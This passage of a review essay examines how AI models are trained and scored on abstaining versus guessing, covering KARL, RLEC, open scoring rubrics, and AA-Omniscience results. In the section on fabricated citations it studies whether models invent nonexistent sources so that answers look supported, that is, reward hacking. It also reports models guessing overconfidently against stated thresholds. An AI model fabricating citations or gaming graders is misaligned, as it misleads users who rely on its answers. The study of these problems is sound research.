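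Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, keeps abstention in training but makes its reward depend on the question. If at least one response in a group of responses to the same question is correct, KARL treats abstentions as errors. If none is correct, it rewards them. In the first of two training stages, half of the data has a binary reward, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. When all of the first-stage data had a binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

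On Natural Questions, KARL's Llama model got 42.7% of questions right and 16.7% wrong, both higher than with the three-way reward. Its Qwen model got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much errors count against correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward for Llama (26.0 compared with 23.4 points per 100 questions) but lower for Qwen (2.1 compared with 6.8).

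KARL's rule also implies a low threshold for answering. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right and the trainer samples eight answers, there is an 83% chance that at least one is correct. KARL will therefore usually discourage abstaining on such a question.

A fixed penalty for errors suits only one kind of use. In RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, the user states a target accuracy in the prompt, such as 90%, and the model either answers or abstains. During training, the penalty for an error matches the target. Wu and colleagues had tried this before, but the target had no effect on their model's behavior. He and colleagues attribute that failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they leave out.

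Without the division, the largest penalties can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so for a target of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers go from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9. When He and colleagues fixed b at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and when they fixed b at 1, the model didn't learn to distinguish the targets.

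They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, with targets from 0% to 90%. Across eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on models trained with a binary reward, with TruthRL's reward or with Wu and colleagues' earlier method. On contest mathematics, even small changes in the target affected RLEC's model, and as the target rose, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones.

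RLEC also showed no sign of collapsing into complete abstention. Its mixture of targets may help, because when the target is low, answering raises the expected score on most questions. At the end of training, when b is 1, a model that answers every question scores, on average, its accuracy minus the average target of about 40%, so it gains points if its accuracy is higher than that.

When RLEC had to answer, it got 57.4% of all the test questions right, compared with 58.2% for the binary-trained model, so learning to abstain had only slightly reduced its ability to answer. A larger model with 30 billion parameters gave similar results.

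But 81% accuracy is still below a target of 90%, and the shortfall was much larger on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, both RLEC models were right on fewer than 10% of the questions when they had to answer. When they could abstain, their accuracy on the questions they answered was 37 to 38 percentage points below the target, averaged over the ten targets. They did better than the binary-trained models but would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

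## Experiments on finished models

Outsiders can't retrain the models companies release, but they can tell a model how a test scores its answers and check whether it abstains more when wrong answers lose more points. If it does, clearer instructions could reduce its guessing; otherwise, an error penalty will lower its score without changing its answers.

### Stating the scoring rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal for open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no scoring rule and then with a rule added to each question. They instructed the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below 50%, 75% or 90%, with an abstention earning 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points respectively. These thresholds correspond to error penalties of 1, 3 and 9. For a penalty of 0, they instructed the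 model to make its best guess and never abstain.

The researchers scored each model with and without their consistency check, which makes the model abstain if two of its answers disagree. When the stated penalty is 0, abstaining is pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The table shows average scores on the penalty scale, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
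|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered the score only in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy. With open rubrics, the check raised the score at every penalty the researchers tried.

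The second column shows that a penalty favors the check even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the rule matters at penalty 0, where it lets the system switch from abstaining to guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from choosing between two answers.

Stating the rule also changed what the models did without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when it saw no rule, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it saw a rule instructing it to guess. If its other answers stayed the same, it got roughly a quarter of the previously declined questions right, compared with just over half of those it had answered, so it had been fairly good at choosing which questions to decline.

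The same instruction to guess reversed the order of two smaller OpenAI models.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini by a small but statistically significant 1.6 percentage points. Its lower accuracy on the ordinary test was therefore due to abstaining, not to knowing less. The instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which already answered nearly everything. It reduced GPT-5-mini's abstention rate by about 62 percentage points, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default.

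The four large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the scores, which range from −0.05 to −0.31 at a penalty of 3 and from −1.01 to −1.50 at a penalty of 9. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score, −1.50. Even if it still got 71% of the questions right, it must have got about 25% wrong, since 0.71 − 9 × 0.25 is roughly −1.5. So at most about 74% of its answers were correct, although it was told to answer only if it was at least 90% likely to be right.

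Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. A negative score could also come from a model that estimates its chances of being right well but ignores the threshold.

### Whether models apply the threshold

To separate these causes, researchers need the model's own estimate of its chances of being correct. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to state their confidence and to choose whether to answer or abstain. They specified the penalty for an error in the prompt and varied it up to 100 points.

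On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the penalty had little effect on how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the threshold rule, applied to its own stated confidence, only 26% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's did so 40% of the time. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

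The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. Every model's score improved. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below zero because the stated confidences were far too high. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89% confidence with a calibration error of 0.50. Wang and colleagues emphasize that models fail to act on their own confidence estimates, but at least on this test, the estimates were also poor.

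Other prompts do make models abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, gave them principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and announced payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for an abstention. These payoffs put the answering threshold at (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 70%. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess to see what answer the model had withheld.

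On PopQA, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt it answered 56%, and 36% of its answers were wrong. It abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and on 19% of those it would have got right. This is an improvement, but under the announced scoring the model scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have scored by always abstaining.

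A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%, and Llama-3-8B only 0.2%.

Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of any part of their prompt. Moon summarizes their payoff tests as showing far more sensitivity to this reward than to the error penalty. Some of that difference follows from the threshold rule. Starting from the payoffs above, adding 0.1 to the abstention reward raises the threshold from 70% to 75%, while adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it only to about 71%. But a model might also abstain more often just because the prompt mentions a reward for it, whatever the reward's size.

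Moon tested this by separately varying the threshold and whether the prompt offered the option to abstain. The main models were twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, from the post-training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They answered 500 trivia questions under Kalai and colleagues' stated rule, with and without an extra line that read "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often they abstained on average.

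| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect when the line was present, and without it abstention fell by 5.5 points when it should have risen. A model with a fixed estimate of its chances on a question should, if it declines at one threshold, also decline at a higher one, but one checkpoint's decisions broke this rule on 40% of the questions.

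Small changes in wording affected the abstention rate more than the threshold value did. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

Moon acknowledges that a model could apply all three thresholds correctly and still abstain at a flat rate of about 92%, if it gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. Such estimates would be too pessimistic, because the models had usable information about which answers were right. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, adjusted the resulting probabilities to match its actual accuracy, and had a program apply the threshold. The program showed answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions at the three thresholds, and 71%, 82% and 89% of these answers were right.

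This adjustment used the correct answers to the test questions, which nobody has in ordinary use. When Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another about more obscure facts, the program scored lower at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining.

In another test, the models did not have to estimate their own accuracy. Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. With a stated probability of 80%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.04. A gradual response to the probability also lowers this score, but the models would have scored well above 0.04 if the threshold had strongly affected their decisions.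 Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, yet their abstention rate on real questions rose by only about 3 percentage points between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

Moon also tried to teach the skill to OLMo 3, one of the four models, using examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. It had apparently learned something about particular prompts rather than the rule. The RLEC models from He and colleagues, which were trained with a range of targets during reinforcement learning, responded much more sensibly.

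These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the four large models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds. Even so, a model that abstains more after being told a scoring rule isn't necessarily applying it, so a test has to vary the threshold to find out.

### When nobody states a threshold

People who use chatbots seldom say how sure an answer has to be. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" without indicating how serious an error would be, and got three different wrong answers, one of them "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

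Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use for this reason. A model could follow every stated threshold and still invent an expansion of PGGB when the user states no threshold. Good results with open rubrics would therefore not guarantee fewer hallucinations in ordinary conversations.

The case for open rubrics is that they remove a penalty for good default behavior. GPT-5-mini often abstains when the prompt states no scoring rule, and guesses when told to. Abstaining by default puts it behind o4-mini on an ordinary accuracy test but doesn't lower its score under an open rubric. However, a model that guesses by default and follows stated rules would score just as well, so the default still needs a separate test. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such a test could weigh each error by the harm it would do in context, though they admit that this harm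 is hard to assess.

A company could also state a threshold on its users' behalf in the instructions it places before every conversation. Moon's results suggest that the company would need to test the wording carefully.

### Where the decision to answer forms

Nguyen and colleagues studied how ten open models decide whether to answer questions that come with no scoring rule. They measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining before it wrote anything, and traced which parts of the network produced the lean.

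A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and a block that processes the result. Each of these parts adds its output to a running total. The model uses this total to score the possible first tokens, so researchers can calculate how much each part contributes to the lean.

Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each part and left the rest of the model unchanged. They tuned the gates to strengthen the tendency to answer answerable questions and weaken the tendency to answer unanswerable ones. One run also pushed all the gates open, and another pushed them all closed. They labeled a part as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite the push to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the push to open. Between 2% and 12% of the parts in each model received one of these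 labels.

The parts of the model that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers. Even on unanswerable questions where the model ended up abstaining, its lean towards answering grew through the first 80% of the layers and then dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when this late correction is too weak to reverse the earlier lean towards answering.

Their interventions support only part of this account. Multiplying the output of the abstention parts by up to 3 reduced wrong leans towards answering from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrong leans towards abstaining from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Strengthening the correction therefore traded one kind of error for the other, much as a higher threshold would.

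The starting figures also aren't evidence of a general inclination to answer. Before any intervention, the models wrongly leaned towards abstaining about as often as they wrongly leaned towards answering. They mainly struggled to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When the researchers removed the parts that supposedly promote answering, far more decisions switched from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues propose that these parts help separate the two kinds of question, so removing them damages the whole decision. That is plausible, but it means that the labels are a better guide to a part's role in telling questions apart than to whether it promotes answering or abstaining.

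The small classifier that took these parts' contributions as input provides the better evidence that models fail to use information they have. It cut wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%, and on two sets of questions not used in its training, it was right about 7 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning.

All ten models had gone through post-training, and the researchers didn't compare them with earlier versions. The results therefore can't show whether scoring, or any other part of training, produced this pattern.

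### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compares versions of the same models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Here, a model would do this by citing nonexistent sources that make its answer look supported. The researcher registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

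The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to have memorized the obscure works, so if it fabricates only because it can't retrieve the citation, it should behave similarly in the last two groups. The registered prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most for the obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is greatest.

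Twelve checkpoints answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 responses. The checkpoints came from three models, each saved after pretraining, after training on example responses, after preference training, and in its final form. A program looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm.

For obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models. This is partly because pretrained models rarely cite anything. One gave a citation in only 5% of its responses, while its final version did so in 76%.

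Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones, contrary to the prediction. With twelve checkpoints, the odds ratio comparing the two slopes was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The researcher then added three more checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%, and the odds ratio fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). The second result is reasonable evidence against the prediction.

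Binary rewards also don't easily explain the timing of the rise. Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after training on example responses, which involves no reward. They rose to 17 times as high after preference training and stayed there in the final models. For two of the three models, that last stage was RLVR. RLVR therefore did not noticeably add to the fabrication of citations, though this comparison does not test whether developers select models that guess.

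The largest effect came from changing the prompt. When a prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models and fell from 9% to under 1% in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised the post-trained models' share only to about 45%, so length explains little of the increase. The fall in the pretrained models is less certain, because one pretrained model among the three models added later rose from 48% to 72%.

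These figures depend on a judge that makes mistakes. In a sample that one person labeled by hand, about 78% of the citations the judge called fabricated were fabricated, and it caught about 78% of the fabricated ones. The researcher also had to correct the registered procedure, which had accepted some database matches too readily. Under the uncorrected procedure, the gap between asking for citations and asking for length was 13 points instead of 28, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

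Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions. If a model complies with a request for two citations but can't look them up, it will invent them, even if no reward ever favored guessing. The researcher accepts that the experiment can't rule this out and judges reward hacking possible but unproven. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

Telling the models in the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation also reduced citing. The share of responses containing any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all twelve checkpoints.

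Another experiment in the study suggests that raters who count sources without checking them would reward fabrication, an incentive separate from binary scoring. The researcher trained a simple evaluator on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but never on whether the cited works exist. The evaluator scored the post-trained model's response above the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance.

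A model's internal activity may also distinguish real citations from invented ones. In a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, a classifier trained on this activity ranked a fabricated citation as more suspect than a real one 89% of the time, on questions left out of its training. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. The signal was present while the model was writing the citation, but the researcher did not test whether a program could use it to prevent fake ones.

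## What benchmarks reward and how released models behave

Choosing models by accuracy can preserve guessing only if the tests that developers care about give no credit for abstaining. To check this, Kalai and colleagues reviewed how ten benchmarks are scored.

The ten came from four leaderboards that were popular in June 2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine results from several existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test of their own.

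| Benchmark | Task | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| IFEval | Writing that must follow exact instructions | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| Omni-MATH | Competition mathematics | HELM | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real chatbot users | HELM | Some |
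| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Open LLM | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Open LLM | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Its own | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Its own | None |

In WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, but this scale may still reward guessing. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to responses that don't help the user solve the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to "fair" responses that contain factual errors or hallucinations. If the grader follows these instructions, some false answers score higher than an abstention, which is a stronger incentive to guess than binary scoring provides. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the instructions and didn't test how graders treat actual abstentions.

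They also point out that many benchmarks use language models as judges, and that these judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A bluff can therefore earn a point even when it is wrong.

The review is good evidence about the best-known tests of mid-2025. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Stanford's 2025 AI Index both used several of them. But the review doesn't show which tests companies rely on to decide what to release. And not every test on the list encourages false statements of fact. IFEval, for example, might require a summary without commas, a task that gives a model little reason to abstain.

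### Why a separate calibration score doesn't help

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but its main ranking uses accuracy, so a model that abstains ranks lower no matter how well calibrated it is.

Kalai and colleagues give two examples to show why calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. If it stated the same confidence but answered every question correctly, its calibration error would be 100%.

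On a very hard test, the calibration error can also add little information beyond the accuracy. If a model always claims certainty, its calibration error is the share of answers it gets wrong. When Kalai and colleagues wrote their paper, every reported accuracy on the exam was below 30%, and most calibration errors were above 70%.

### A test that subtracts errors

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy or were already public.

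Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines two measures besides accuracy. One is the net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100. Its error penalty is 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its net score is 60 − 20 = 40 and its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. This means that when the model failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. Of the 80 answers it gave, only 20, or 25%, were wrong.

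### Whether the main rankings have changed

When OpenAI announced the 2025 preprint, it warned that an extra hallucination test would have little effect against hundreds of tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore wanted the main scores to change. One prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has partly made this change. The index combines several benchmarks into a single number, and version 4, launched in January 2026, included AA-Omniscience. In version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 10% of the index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate.

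The combination can discourage guessing quite strongly. The imaginary model above earns 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.5 = 8.5 index points from AA-Omniscience. If it answers one more question instead of abstaining, a right answer adds about 0.04 points and a wrong one takes away about 0.13. Answering therefore pays only if its chance of being right is above roughly 77%. In general, if s is the share of questions a model does not get right and h is its hallucination rate, the answering threshold on a long test is

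1/(1 + 2s − h).

Unlike the threshold for the net score, this one depends on the model's other answers and can exceed 100%, as it does for a model that gets 68% right and 22% wrong and abstains on 10%. That model would lower its index score even by replacing an abstention with an answer certain to be right. Its accuracy would rise, but its hallucination rate would rise enough to outweigh the gain, because the same number of errors would be divided by a smaller number of responses that were not right.

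AA-Omniscience is only a small part of the ranking, however. Half of the index comes from five tests scored pass or fail on each attempt, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. One of them, HLE-Diamond, is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam that still gives no credit for abstaining. A model that became more cautious everywhere could gain on AA-Omniscience and lose on HLE-Diamond.

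Artificial Analysis has gone further in a separate ranking, the Decision Index. It is meant mainly for decision models, which choose among fixed options and give each one a probability. If p is the probability of the chosen option and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Artificial Analysis gives most questions a score of

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

This score adds 1 to the RLCR reward and multiplies the result by 50, so the same response maximizes both. The questions include multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Part of an exam that Kalai and colleagues had listed as binary is therefore now graded with a proper scoring rule, though not in the ranking most people use to compare chatbots.

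Another change penalizes hallucination without rewarding abstention. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work with the company Harvey, and the latest version gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. A model can therefore expect a higher score if it leaves out a doubtful claim that it doesn't need. But a failed document scores zero, the same as no document, so a model loses nothing by handing in one that is probably wrong.

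### From GPT-5.5 to the models of late 2026

The table compares leading models on AA-Omniscience in April and early November 2026. Artificial Analysis published two of the three measures for each model. The remaining figures are calculated from those two using the measures' definitions, so they are approximate. "Neither" covers abstentions and partial answers.

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
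|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the three April models but the lowest net score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) attributes its 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 on the benchmark mostly to better factual recall and only slightly to less hallucination. GPT-5.5 also led the overall Intelligence Index by 3 points, so a model that almost never abstained could still top a ranking that included a penalty for errors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more than seven months after announcing its researchers' case against accuracy-based scoring.

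OpenAI's hallucination rate has since fallen. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. If Astra got 68% of the questions right, as Fable 5.1 did, it would have answered about 19% of them incorrectly, roughly half of GPT-5.5's share.

The test version changed between April and November, which makes small differences unreliable. But models scored only 2 points lower on average in version 1.1 than in the first version, so the change can't account for a fall from 86% to 59%.

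The new Intelligence Index gives OpenAI a real incentive to make Astra more cautious. Cutting Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% would add 2.4 points to its score if nothing else changed, almost half of the 5 points it gained over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience would have to fall by 24 percentage points to cancel that gain.

### Whether accurate models guess more

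The most accurate models have often been frequent guessers. When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had a higher net score. Gemini 3 Pro soon passed both with a net score of 13, mainly because of its greater knowledge. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, so most gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Fable 5 later came first in accuracy but 15th in non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

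In November 2026 the pattern still held at the top of the accuracy ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Astra gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. But high accuracy doesn't require frequent guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon had about 59% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 11%. It was at least as accurate as GPT-5.5 had been in April, with about an eighth as many wrong answers.

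Some of the association between accuracy and hallucination rate follows from the definition of the rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right and 30% wrong and abstains on 30%. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to two-thirds of the questions it had abstained on, it gets 60% right and 30% wrong and abstains on 10%. Its hallucination rate rises to 75%, although it makes no more errors than before. The share of wrong answers among all questions is a better guide to whether a new model misleads users more often.

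A ranking by accuracy would put Fable 5.1 above Gemini 4 Carbon but miss Fable's additional errors. Fable fully answered about 27 percentage points more of the questions, which added about 9 points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones. Someone who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good should prefer Carbon. If a right answer earns one point, the two models tie when an error loses about 0.54 points, which corresponds to an answering threshold of 35%. Fable is the better choice only when the penalty is smaller than that.

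Carbon may also know nearly as much as Fable. It would match Fable's accuracy if it guessed correctly on about a quarter of the questions it did not fully answer. Claude Opus 4.5 reached roughly that rate when told to guess on SimpleQA, but GPT-5-mini did far worse. Only testing both models with instructions to guess could show how much of the accuracy gap comes from a difference in knowledge.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough to identify a good model either. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so its accuracy must have been at most about 48%, well below Carbon's.

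### Net scores in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones in its own testing, and includes this net score in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three tests that use the score, all without web search: AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA Verified and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions.

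On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score (right minus wrong) of 33.1. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. The net score depends heavily on the penalty for errors. With 3 points off for each error instead of 1, Mythos Preview would score −20.9, below the zero it would get by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score better than accuracy but object that its threshold, which favors answering only when confidence is above 50%, doesn't suit every use.

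A later card describes the trade-off in their theory. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A developer choosing by accuracy would prefer Mythos 5.1, even though its net score is slightly lower.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 anyway, but this is weak evidence that accuracy drove the decision. The difference in net score was small, and a company also weighs coding ability, safety, cost and other factors. The card does show that a developer can measure the errors that guessing causes and still release a model that guesses more.

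### Why the comparisons don't identify a cause

Artificial Analysis penalized guessing more heavily in a prominent ranking during 2026, and the hallucination rates of OpenAI's and Google's models fell that year. Outsiders can't tell whether the ranking change contributed to the drop, because both companies also changed their models' size, training data, rewards and reasoning effort, and they don't publish enough to separate the effects. The companies may also have been responding to customer complaints rather than to a benchmark.

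Anthropic's results don't fit a simple trend. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% in April, while Fable 5.1's was about 69% in November. The models belong to different product lines, and Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly, so part of the rise may come from how the rate is defined. But Fable 5.1 also got slightly more questions wrong.

Differences among companies are a harder problem for the scoring explanation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models are all tested on the same public benchmarks, yet their hallucination rates in November ranged from 4% to about 69%. Shared benchmarks alone can't explain such large differences, so either the companies give these benchmarks different weight or something else, such as their private training rewards, has a strong effect.

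Some published results for Claude Fable 5 mix the answers of two models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Fable 5, an evaluator could let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. The Fable 5.1 results above are labeled "Default Fallback", which suggests a similar arrangement.

Models don't seem to have gained much by memorizing published test questions. Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions for 86 models and found that net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average. A developer could still train a model to abstain on short expert questions without changing how it answers everyday ones.

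### Whether users want models that abstain

Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that better tests might change little, because users may favor confident answers and estimating uncertainty takes extra computing time. On this view, a company that made its chatbot guess less would lose users to a rival, even if leaderboards rewarded caution.

Nirman and colleagues found a preference for confident falsehoods, which supports the point about users. People often can't tell that an answer is false when they read it, but they notice an abstention at once.

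Some weak evidence points the other way. On Arena.ai, users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In late April 2026, Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories and GPT-5.5 ranked seventh for text, even though GPT-5.5 abstained far less than Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience. Users may have preferred the Claude models for their style or other abilities, but GPT-5.5's readiness to guess was not enough to make users prefer it. Google also sells the Gemini 4 models to the public, even though they often abstain on hard questions.

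Demand also depends on what the model is used for. A lawyer who files a document that cites an invented case may face serious consequences, and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, helped design the legal test that gives such work no credit. Buyers like these have much more reason to compare products by net score than someone who asks a chatbot for film recommendations.

The objection about cost is strongest against methods that need several answers. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, for example, more than doubles the computing needed. Their experiment put 4,326 questions to four large models, using five versions of the prompt, and cost $2,778.56. That is about 3 cents per question for each model and prompt, including both answers and the comparison. Three cents is little for a medical or legal question but a lot for a free service that answers billions of casual ones.

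Kalai and colleagues reply in OpenAI's announcement that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. This is true but only partly answers the objection, because calibration alone isn't enough to identify which questions a model should decline, and identifying them may take more computation.

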